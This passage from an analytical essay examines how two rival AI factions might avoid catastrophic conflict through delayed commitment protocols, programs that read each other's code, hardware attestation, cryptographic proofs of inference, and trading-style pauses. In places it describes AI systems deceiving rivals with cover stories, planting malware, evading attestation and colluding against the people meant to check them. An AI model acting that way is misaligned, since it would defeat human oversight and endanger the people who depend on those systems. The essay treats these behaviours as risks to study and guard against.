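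The proposal also fits A and B badly. It concerns superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that influence each other only by simulating each other. Each can put off simulating the other for as long as it likes, whereas A can't put off noticing that B has cut A's power.

#### The boomerang protocol

A third proposal, the "boomerang" protocol, lets both sides commit early but delays the moment at which a commitment becomes binding. Its name comes from a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out, giving that driver one last chance to catch it. The protocol needs a shared register, such as a public blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each side publishes a commitment and enforces the result. It has three basic rules:

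- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and no one can shorten the delay.
- Before the delay ends, each side sends the register a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The seal is a cryptographic code that fixes the decision without revealing it. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so a side has no safe way to prove its resolve ahead of time.
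- Only the side that published later can make its decision depend on the other's.

With a delay of one second, the dispute over the power station might go like this:

1. At 0.00 seconds, A publishes a demand for most of the power.
2. At 0.02 seconds, B publishes the same demand for itself, before A's message has reached it.
3. Both then see the clash, and the register shows that A was first.
4. Before 1.00 seconds, A seals a decision to keep its demand.
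5. Before 1.02 seconds, B seals a decision to withdraw if A keeps its demand.
6. Once both deadlines have passed, A and B reveal their decisions. The register binds A and releases B.

A gets 8 and B gets 2, whereas two ordinary commitments would have left both with nothing. If A had withdrawn, B's demand would have stood. An optional fourth rule helps the sides escape a poor bargain made in haste. A can make its decision conditional on a later offer from B, so it can give up its demand knowing that B must keep its side of a better deal.

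Under the protocol, A still gains by publishing first, but the race is limited to the opening moment, and a side that publishes hastily can change its mind afterwards. The delay would be especially valuable to fast thinkers, who could think a great deal in one second about a clash that both sides can now see.

The protocol has several weaknesses. B could keep its demand anyway, either in the hope that A would back down or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable third party to seal and submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the delay ended. The protocol also works only if commitments outside the register are harder to make or less convincing, and its proposer thinks the hardest part is getting everyone to adopt it. AI factions have no authority above them to run a register, and each could rewrite its own code.

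The delay itself is a problem if A and B can disable each other in less than a second. Neither could safely leave its threat open to withdrawal unless it could survive an attack during the delay or trusted that none was coming.

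## Whether faster reasoning lets rivals verify intentions

A faction does not have to rely on fixed rules if it still has some decision time. As the room-to-check hypothesis predicts, A could use even one second to try to find out whether B has attacked, what B can do, and what B will do next. Each question depends on different evidence, and fast thinking helps more with some than with others. The times below are rough.

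| Question | Main evidence | Time to obtain it | What faster reasoning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has B attacked? | Logs, sensor readings, captured malware | Milliseconds for A's own logs, longer for records held elsewhere | A lot, because sorting the data is most of the work |
| What can B do? | Power use, network traffic, inspections | Days to years | Some help with analysis, none with access |
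| What will B do? | Past behaviour, messages, B's code | 0.1 seconds for a message, no fixed time for code | A lot if A can read B's code, little otherwise |

### What A can find out

Much of the evidence about an attack is on A's own machines, and the quick AI-run investigation at Hugging Face is evidence that faster analysis helps. Working out who was responsible is harder because attackers often go through someone else's machines, and faster reasoning alone does not give A access to those machines' logs.

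Arms inspectors have traditionally found out what a rival can do by measuring physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is measuring how much computing a rival does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation a data centre's owner could hide from someone who saw only its power use. In the worst case, power readings from NVIDIA A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity, and one deliberate scheme hid at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

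These checks need access to B's site, and even then A would learn only part of what it needs to know. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. A could learn something about how fast B can think by counting B's chips, but the count would not show whether B already has a backdoor into A's power controls, because a backdoor needs hardly any computing power.

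B's next move is the hardest thing for A to establish, because B may not have decided yet and might be waiting to see what A does. In Payne's games, past behaviour was a poor guide near the deadlines, and a model's visible reasoning is an imperfect guide to its intentions. B's code would be better evidence if A could understand it and be sure that code was controlling B.

### A one-second check

Suppose A and B are 10,000 km apart, both think at 1,000 times human speed, and A has one second to decide. A puts the chance that B is attacking at 20%. The check might go like this:

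1. At 0.00 seconds, A finds commands in its power controls that it did not send. It asks B about them and starts reading its own logs.
2. At 0.05 seconds, the question reaches B. A has had the equivalent of 50 seconds to think, and its copies have found that the commands came through a contractor's account.
3. At 0.25 seconds, B's reply arrives. B denies sending the commands and attaches its record of outgoing traffic.
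4. A asks the network operator that carries B's traffic for its own record. This arrives at 0.40 seconds and shows no connection between B and the contractor.
5. At 0.50 seconds, A has compared the records and asks B about a gap in them. The explanation arrives at 0.65 seconds.
6. A has 0.35 seconds left to choose, equivalent to nearly six minutes of human thinking.

B's denial is almost no evidence, because B would deny attacking whether or not it was. The operator's record is better evidence. If the record looks clean in 90% of false alarms and 30% of real attacks, a clean record divides the odds of an attack by three and lowers A's estimate of that chance from 20% to about 8%.

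A could complete this check in a second only because it reasons faster than any human. But the step that changed its conclusion also depended on an outsider that kept its own records and answered immediately.

### Programs that read each other

In the most ambitious version of the room-to-check hypothesis, A and B read each other's decision-making programs. This could keep the peace even between rivals like Fearon's gunslingers, whose promises not to shoot aren't credible. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5.

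| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 1, 1 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| **A strikes** | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual holding to mutual striking, but each gains by striking, so both strike and get 0.

Now suppose A and B each hand the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program with two rules:

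- If the other program's code is identical to this code, hold.
- Otherwise, strike.

If both sides submit this program, both hold and get 1. If B submits anything else, even a version with one extra character, A's program strikes and B gets at most 0. Neither side gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on trust or future dealings between the sides. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that any stable outcome of the original game stays stable when players submit programs. Two programs that always strike are therefore also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

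#### Proofs instead of matching code

Two factions that developed separately would never have identical code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that try to prove what their opponents will do. One such program strikes unless it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that its opponent will hold. If its proofs are sound, it never holds against a program that strikes.

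When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch and colleagues put the case to about 100 computer science students and academics, and around 95% guessed that both searches would fail. In fact both programs hold if the limit is high enough. The argument relies on a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence that says, "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs will hold."
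2. Suppose a proof of the sentence exists. The programs can then also prove that both of them will hold.
3. Each program holds once it finds such a proof, so both hold. That is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true.
4. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence. Both programs can find it, and so both hold.

By the same kind of argument, two programs that hold unless they can prove the other will strike end up striking each other, even though their rule looks friendlier. Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when one kind of program meets the other. Although each program is only a few lines long, the question stayed open for four years, until Duclaux and colleagues settled it with computer-checked proofs.

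The limit on proof length is dangerous for A and B because both strike if they run out of time before finding the proof. A program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs exponentially more time for longer proofs. With an alphabet of 30 characters, thinking 1,000 times faster would let it reach proofs only about two characters longer in the same time. Agreeing where to look would save A and B far more time than thinking faster. Critch and colleagues point out that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof first.

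Another design holds with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other side's program and copies its choice. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain until one of them holds, after about 100 steps on average, and every earlier step copies that choice. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program and the proof-based kind also hold against each other, so A and B would not need to use the same code or the same method.

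#### How well AI models read strategic code

All of this is theory, but there is some experimental evidence. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, even with comments and names that hinted at the strategy's behavior removed from the code.

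If A could read B's code with that accuracy and predicted that B would hold, A's estimate of an attack would fall from 20% to 3%. Predicting a strike would raise the estimate to 65%, still below the 80% strike threshold in the earlier example. Newer models would probably do better. But the models were less accurate when a strategy used randomness, and some agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code, though the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall.

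Partial knowledge of a rival can also help. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. The researchers see this as a danger, because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same knowledge to collude against people.

A faction's choices would come mostly from neural networks, which are much harder to read than a short program. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for interpreting networks do not yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) add that two separately trained systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers have coordinated.

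#### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Reading a rival's code would also reveal things the rival wants to hide, and in Fearon's account the wish to hide them is part of why private information causes wars. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. If A and B are the two sides, A does not know whether B is strong or weak, but thinks B is probably weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose, for illustration, that A gains 0.2 by attacking the right place and loses 0.3 by attacking the wrong one.

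With even odds, guessing where the weak point is loses A 0.05 on average, so A leaves it alone. If B proves its strength by letting A inspect its forces, A also learns where the weak point is and can gain 0.2 for certain. A strong B therefore refuses the inspection. A still expects B to be weak, so it offers too little, and they fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information conditionally. B's program would reveal its secrets only to a program that reveals its own and keeps to an agreed peaceful division. If A's program did anything else, B's would reveal nothing and punish it. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it would get under punishment, including peaceful divisions that ordinary disclosure cannot reach. To keep the programs from waiting for each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally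 with a small probability, which a rival can exploit slightly.

One practical problem is that A may be able to read B's secrets in the code before B's program has decided whether to share them. DiGiovanni and Clifton's answer builds on the idea of letting copies of both sides inspect each other. The copies would meet in a sealed machine, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything but the agreed result. A and B would still have to trust the machine, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency the idea requires.

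### What faster thinking cannot fix

Suppose B and ordinary criminals are equally likely to use accounts like the contractor's, and A's log shows only that somebody used that account. A then can't tell from the log whether this was an attack by B or an ordinary crime, no matter how long A studies it.

Testing more explanations can even mislead A. If each wrong explanation has a 1% chance of fitting the data by coincidence, and A tests 1,000 of them, about ten will fit. Some will imply innocent intentions and some hostile ones. To choose between them, A needs new data or a good reason for favouring one that it had before seeing the data.

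B can also use its speed to lie. In the 0.15 seconds it took to answer A's first question, B had the equivalent of two and a half minutes to invent a cover story, and it could have prepared one in advance. A's best defence is to ask about facts it can check itself. If B's false record has an independent 20% chance of conflicting with each of ten such facts, A has an 89% chance of catching the lie. This defence fails if B has already broken into A's logs and knows which facts A can check.

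A rival can also mislead without lying. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player A, who chooses the option with the best guaranteed result. Going left could bring A 0 or 2, and going right could bring 1 or 3, so A goes right. If B truthfully rules out the outcome worth 0, going left guarantees A 2, so A switches, which raises B's payoff from 2 to 3. In a crisis, a rival could do the same by revealing only the true facts that lead its opponent to choose what the rival wants.

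### Proving which software is running

Even if A can read code perfectly, it learns nothing useful when B shows it one program and runs another. B could also run the program it showed during the check and replace it afterwards. Engineers have developed partial solutions to both problems, mainly for customers who rent computers from companies they do not fully trust.

#### Signed reports from the hardware

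In remote attestation, a computer's hardware produces a signed measurement of the software on it. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, describe the process for machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. If B had such a machine, a check by A would go roughly like this:

1. A sends a new random number, which prevents B from replaying an old report.
2. The hardware measures the software and signs a report, using keys that trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
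3. A checks the signatures and asks the manufacturer's online service whether it has cancelled any of the certificates.
4. A compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.

Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H200 chip. That is slightly too slow for the one-second check, and faster reasoning would barely shorten it because chips and servers perform most of the check. In a 15-minute missile crisis, A could repeat the check more than 700 times. Both sides can also check each other. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), two parties verified each other's fresh reports in all 144 sessions of a test.

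Running a model on protected hardware slows it down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% less text per second. Schambach and colleagues found losses of 35% to 63% on the H200. A faction that feared being slower than its rival might refuse to accept the slowdown.

B could also cheat despite the reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so attestation may miss later changes. Each report covers only the machine that produced it, and B could attack from another. Schambach and colleagues do not address side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. If B made its own chips or obtained a manufacturer's keys, it could sign a false report.

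#### Mathematical proofs about a model

Cryptographic proofs rely less on the chip maker. B commits to a model by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. B can later prove that this model produced a particular output from a particular input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that such proofs are slow to make but quick to check.

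Systems for proving a model's output have quickly become faster. According to *DiFR* (2025), one leading system would have taken about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (a token is a word or part of one). Xia and colleagues list a newer system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, or 2,000 tokens in 38 seconds. The comparison is rough because the systems use different hardware and levels of security.

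Two other approaches prove something narrower. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove how well a committed model performs on a text that the other side chooses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the complete proof with spot checks. The model's owner commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, and the checker follows a few random paths back from the output to the input.

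| What B proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to make | Time to check | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete pass through the model | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
| A complete text (DeepProve) | 124 million | 0.34 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s | Xia and colleagues |
| A complete text (Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | Not given | Xia and colleagues |
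| Performance on a chosen text | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Spot checks of one calculation | 7 billion | 0.006 s | 0.012 s | Anchuri and colleagues |

In one second, Attestable could prove about 40 words of B's output, perhaps enough for a decision but not for the reasoning behind it. The spot checks would take well under a second, most of it spent sending messages across the network. But the checks are designed to detect a substantially different model, so they might miss a small change, and they reveal information about the model's inner workings.

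Anchuri and colleagues recommend spot checks when the owner answers many queries and faces a penalty if caught. A company that overcharges its customers meets these conditions, but B may not if it expects to disable A within the next second.

None of these proofs shows that the committed model controls B's weapons. B could prove what a peaceful model wrote while a different system carried out an attack. To rule this out, B would have to build weapons that accept orders only from the committed model, and A would have to inspect them.

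### When more confirmations do not help

Even if one faction finds out the truth and tells the other, they may fail to act on it together. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a long exchange of confirmations can leave two players no better able to coordinate than before.

Suppose A and B have both gone on alert. The cause was either a harmless fault or an attack by a third faction, C. The two are equally likely, and only A knows which it was. The payoffs follow a version of the game in Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*:

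- Staying on alert is worth 0.
- If the cause was a fault and both stand down, each gets 1.
- A side that stands down alone loses 2, and so does any side that stands down when C is attacking.

If the cause was a fault, A's system automatically tells B. B's system automatically confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends at the first loss. On average, 99 messages get through. Yet neither side ever stands down, for the following reasons:

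1. If C attacked, A knows it and stays on alert.
2. If B hears nothing, there is a 99% chance that C attacked, so B stays on alert.
3. If A sends its message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one that got lost, because it was sent first. In that case B heard nothing and is still on alert. A would lose about 0.5 on average by standing down, so it stays on alert.
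4. If B confirms and hears no more, it reasons in the same way. There is a slightly better than even chance that A never got the confirmation and is still on alert.

The same step works after any number of messages. A faster link would let A and B exchange more confirmations, but the last one would always be in doubt. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players.

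The result has limits, some of them encouraging. If A's system could send only one message and B's could not confirm it, A would stand down after sending the message and B after receiving it. They would succeed in 99 out of 100 harmless cases. The automatic confirmations create the problem by giving each side something else to be unsure about.

The argument also depends on a side losing a lot if it stands down alone. If that loss were less than 0.99 instead of 2, A could stand down even without a confirmation, and coordination would become possible again. Assured retaliation could make the loss that small.

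Strzalecki shows that players can coordinate after enough messages if they can follow only a limited number of steps of reasoning and believe that their opponents follow fewer. In an experiment Strzalecki describes, people did this at first, but they needed more and more messages as they repeated the game, and eventually coordination failed. If AI factions reasoned further than people, their coordination might fail sooner.

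A trusted mediator can also help A and B coordinate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* gives an example in which a mediator informs both players equally, and they can coordinate if messages rarely get lost. The design of the exchange can therefore matter more than the number of confirmations, but A and B would have to agree on that design beforehand.

### Checks prepared before a crisis

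Several of the quick checks depend on slow work done earlier. The 131-second proof in the table works only if B has already committed to its model. That commitment takes about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, a 100-billion-parameter model would take three and a half to four hours. A faction that started this work during a one-second crisis could not finish it in time, however fast it reasoned.

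Attestation also needs preparation, because A must know which software measurements to accept. Suppose B updates its software every week and takes a day to tell A. If B is peaceful, one check in seven will still find unfamiliar software. If an attacking B would always run unfamiliar software, a mismatch would raise A's estimate of an attack from 20% to 64%. If B told A within an hour, a mismatch would raise it to about 98%. Better preparation therefore makes the check more informative, but it also makes it much more dangerous for a peaceful B to forget to report an update, because A would be almost certain that B was attacking.

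Some preparation produces evidence that A could examine later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record all network traffic in and out of a data centre. These devices would not find data centres that B had not declared. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how an outsider could rerun selected calculations and expect exactly the same result. Today, small differences between runs let a cheat blame a mismatch on random noise. Both methods are more useful for enforcing an agreement over months than for responding to a sudden alarm, since an attack could be over before A had rerun any calculations.

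Researchers have designed most of these systems for agreements between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to five years to develop methods for checking what AI models are being used for, and one to four years for AI inspectors that could examine secret data and report only a harmless conclusion. Capable AI might shorten the software work, but A and B would still have to install equipment at each other's sites and agree on who could inspect it.

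A check improvised during a crisis can use only the tools already in place and what B chooses to reveal, when B has the most reason to deceive. It can also alarm B. If A suddenly probed B's machines to see what software they were running, B's sensors might record the probe as the start of an attack.

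## Ways to give rivals more time

Checks prepared in peacetime help A only if it has time to run them. A and B could also change their weapons, their hardware or the links between them so that neither has to decide so quickly. Some of these measures work even if only one faction adopts them, but others require both to keep a promise that no higher authority can enforce.

### Surviving a first strike

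A faction that could still retaliate after an attack has less reason to act on a warning. Well-protected backups lower *G*, the amount A saves by striking first in a real attack, which raises the strike threshold, *L* / (*L* + *G*). If *L*, the harm of a mistaken strike, is 80, cutting *G* from 20 to 5 raises the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.94.

In the earlier crisis example, A would then need three positive sensor readings instead of two to reach the threshold, and would make about a fifth as many mistaken strikes.

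However, A has to protect the right things. If it shielded everything it valued so well that a war would hardly hurt it, a mistaken strike would harm it less, and *L* would fall too. With *L* at 20 and *G* at 5, the threshold is back at 0.80.

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green did in 2019, that the nuclear-armed states most confident they could strike back have the least reason to take risks with automation. A state without that confidence may fear losing a fast conventional war before its leaders can make a reasoned decision, and may turn to launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to launch.

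By this argument, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States. Horowitz also links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to its weakness in conventional forces. These examples fit the theory but do not test it, since there is still very little evidence about how militaries will use AI in their nuclear forces. A and B have already automated their decisions, so for them the argument applies to safeguards. A faction that expects to survive can keep a second check that an insecure one might remove to save time.

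#### The case against launching before impact

In *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp estimated how many of the 400 American silo-based missiles would survive if the United States waited until after a Russian attack to launch them. They simulated four kinds of attack, 10,000 times each. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 missiles, and an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles left about 102. The simulations favoured the attacker because they assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disturbed the warheads arriving after it. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

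The 102 surviving missiles could do most of what the full force would have done. Montoya and Kemp estimate that an American strike launched on warning would aim 300 missiles at the bases of Russia's nuclear forces and leave 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, most of those bases would have no missiles left to destroy, so the United States could aim its surviving missiles at the other targets.

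In a real attack, the United States would retaliate anyway, and launching earlier would not reduce the number of explosions on American soil. Launching early therefore matters mainly when the alarm is false. Two types of sensors can confirm that missiles are coming, but confirming that their warheads are armed would require waiting for a detonation.

The simulations count missiles but not the leaders and communication links needed to launch them, which an attack might destroy first. Some defenders of launch under attack also argue that new technology could expose the submarines. Montoya and Kemp reply that there is no evidence of this yet, and that the United States could return to launch under attack if both its submarines and silos became vulnerable.

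#### What could survive of an AI faction

Software is easier to back up than a missile, and A could hide copies of itself in many places. But a stored copy cannot retaliate without chips, electricity, a network connection and some means of attacking B. If A's only spare chips are in the data centre that B destroys, the copy may survive for years without being able to act.

Six months after Iranian drones struck its data centres in March 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced that it could not restore some of the data and computing resources it had lost, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS divides the data centres in each region into groups called availability zones, and keeps the zones far enough apart that one fault should not stop them all. In the United Arab Emirates, it could not recover data from one of three zones.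 In Bahrain, the damage reached several zones and took the whole region offline.

According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain was worse than AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Customers permanently lost data they had kept only in the damaged zones, so a copy in another region would have saved it. Stronger buildings might also help, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

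Distance does not protect A from a flaw that all its sites share. Suppose A has five sites, and an attack by B has a 50% chance of disabling each one. If the sites fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one survives. If there is also a 20% chance that B knows of a flaw in their shared software that would let it disable them all, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 78%, and even a thousand sites could not raise it above 80%. Running different software at some of the sites would protect A better.

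The backups must also be in place before the attack. Sending a terabyte of model weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 80 seconds, which is too long if B needs one second to cut the power.

This protection requires A to duplicate hardware and guard more sites against theft. But it does not rely on any promise from B, so B cannot defeat it by cheating. B also benefits, because A is less likely to attack B by mistake.

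### Distance and lower alert

Barrett and colleagues used their model of accidental nuclear war to test two ways of reducing the risk. In the first, the United States and Russia would keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that a submarine's missile would take as long to arrive as one launched from land. This would give leaders more time to resolve a false alarm. In the second, suggested by Pavel Podvig, each country would secretly take its forces off alert for part of the time.

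The table shows the median estimate of the annual risk. These figures are lower than the averages of 2% and 1% given earlier because a few very high estimates pull the averages up.

| Change | If leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move them away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
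| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower it half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A country that moves its submarines away from a rival gives the rival more time, and benefits because the rival is then less likely to attack it by mistake. But the rival has to believe that the submarines have moved, which is difficult to check because submarines survive by staying hidden. A country could also promise to keep its submarines away and then use them for a short-range surprise attack.

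A country can lower its alert level without its rival's trust. Under Podvig's proposal, an attacker would never know when the other side's forces were off alert, so it would have to assume they were always ready. The danger is that one country might find a way to detect when the other's forces are off alert, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that each country keep testing whether outsiders can detect its alert level.

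The result for lower alert follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a false alarm cannot lead to a launch while forces are off alert. Two countries that are off alert half the time therefore have about half the risk. The model also does not estimate the risk of deliberate war, which Barrett and colleagues say analysts should assess before recommending either measure.

#### Distance in a network conflict

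Moving A's and B's computers farther apart would give them almost no extra time. A signal takes only about 0.1 seconds to travel 20,000 km through optical fibre, and no two places on Earth are farther apart than that. B could give A more time by removing malware it has already planted in A's power controls, much as a country could by moving its submarines away from a rival's coast. B would then have to break in again before it could attack, which could take hours instead of a second.

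B would gain a lot by promising to remove the malware and secretly leaving some behind. A therefore has reason to create the distance on its own, for example by disconnecting its power controls from every outside network. This would slow maintenance, and A would have to send a person or machine to the site for jobs it could otherwise do remotely.

A could also lower its own alert level by keeping its attack tools on disconnected machines that take an hour to reconnect. It would then be unable to strike in response to an alarm that lasted less than an hour. The delay would have to be physical, because a faction could reverse a software setting in milliseconds. A would also need to survive an attack during that hour. Otherwise, it might start reconnecting at the first sign of trouble, and B might notice and do the same.

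### Automatic trading halts

The five-second pause that helped to end the crash of 2010 stopped everyone at once. The US government's guide *Stock market circuit breakers* describes longer halts with the same purpose. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all American share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of its permitted range and stays there for 15 seconds.

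Halts can cause the rush they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market halt with a threshold of 5%. The market triggered it on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell because they fear that a halt will soon prevent them from selling.

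*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in a mathematical model. It also found that real prices became more volatile as the American market approached a halt. That is consistent with the magnet effect but does not show that the halts caused the volatility.

A pause between A and B could have a similar effect. Suppose all attacks must stop once the two sides have disabled 1,000 machines between them. At 900, a losing faction might launch everything it has because it expects the pause to lock in its losses. This resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour near the last turn in Payne's games. Hui Chen, one of the market model's creators, recommends thresholds that ordinary price movements will not reach, and triggers based on signs of a malfunctioning market instead of price alone. The equivalent for A and B would be a pause triggered by signs that their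 systems were reacting to each other, such as a rapid series of retaliatory attacks.

### Removing the reward for being slightly faster

A halt interrupts trading that has already gone wrong, whereas Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose permanently changing how trading works. Most exchanges process orders one by one as they arrive. Suppose a trader is offering shares at $10 when news makes them worth $10.05. The trader rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it, and the first to reach the exchange wins, even if only by a millionth of a second.

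In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at a single price. Firms that want the shares must outbid each other, so they compete on price instead of speed. A firm that is a thousandth of a second faster than its rivals can use its lead only if news comes in the last thousandth of a second of the interval, which happens 1% of the time when the interval is a tenth of a second.

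The races account for about 20% of trading in the shares of Britain's FTSE 100 index, according to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026). In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) studied an exchange that switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. They found that traders then lost substantially more to better-informed rivals. Other trading costs fell, which made up for part of the loss and suggests that batch auctions have costs of their own.

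To apply the idea to A and B, suppose every message between them passed through a relay that delivered messages in batches every ten seconds. If the same alarm prompted both factions to attack, and B reacted 0.1 seconds faster, B's attack would arrive in an earlier batch only 1% of the time and in the same batch as A's the other 99%. But B could still take A by surprise if A was not attacking.

#### Delaying attacks but not defence

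A one-sided delay could reduce that advantage too. *Asymmetric speed bumps* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2019) describes exchanges that delay most orders but process cancellations immediately. A trader can then withdraw an outdated offer before a faster firm accepts it. Two Canadian exchanges, the German exchange Eurex and the Moscow Exchange have introduced such delays.

The relay could likewise hold back commands that might damage a rival's machines but deliver questions, warnings and evidence at once. It could also tell A that a command from B was waiting, giving A up to ten seconds to check the command or disconnect the machines. In the simple strike-or-hold game, if the relay cut the payoff of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.1, A's tipping point would rise from 50% to 90%.

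An exchange can easily tell a cancellation from a purchase, but a relay might not detect an attack that B had disguised as a question. Malware already inside A's power controls could also start without a signal through the relay, since B could have set it to act at a certain time. The delay therefore works only if A has kept its own systems free of malware and has no connections that bypass the relay.

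### Enforcing a pause without an exchange

An exchange can impose a delay because all its traders have to use its computers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty for military AI under which attacks would stop or slow down when a measure of escalation rose too fast, while surveillance continued. The measure would be based on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. The proposal cites the international organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for this kind of cooperation.

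Even an authority with the power to impose a delay may not want to. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why large exchanges have not adopted batch auctions. Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, which earned American share exchanges an estimated $675 million to $790 million in 2015. In the model, the first exchange to switch would gain business, but if the others copied it, all of them would lose the income from selling speed. Similarly, the company that ran a relay between A and B might make more money by selling one of them a faster connection.

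#### Mutual monitoring

A and B could each install devices at the other's sites to check that the pause was still in force. Attestation could help show which software was running, with the weaknesses already described. But detecting a violation does not stop it, so if B ignores the pause and disables A within a second, A still needs some way to punish B.

Suppose peace is worth 1 to B, a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5, and an attack followed by retaliation is worth −1. B then gains by cheating if A's chance of surviving to retaliate is below 20%. A pause that A and B enforce themselves therefore depends on each side's ability to survive an attack, and a vulnerable faction would have good reason not to trust it. Horowitz expects a similar problem among states, because those least sure they could retaliate may be the least willing to sign limits on automatic launch.

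#### Shared infrastructure

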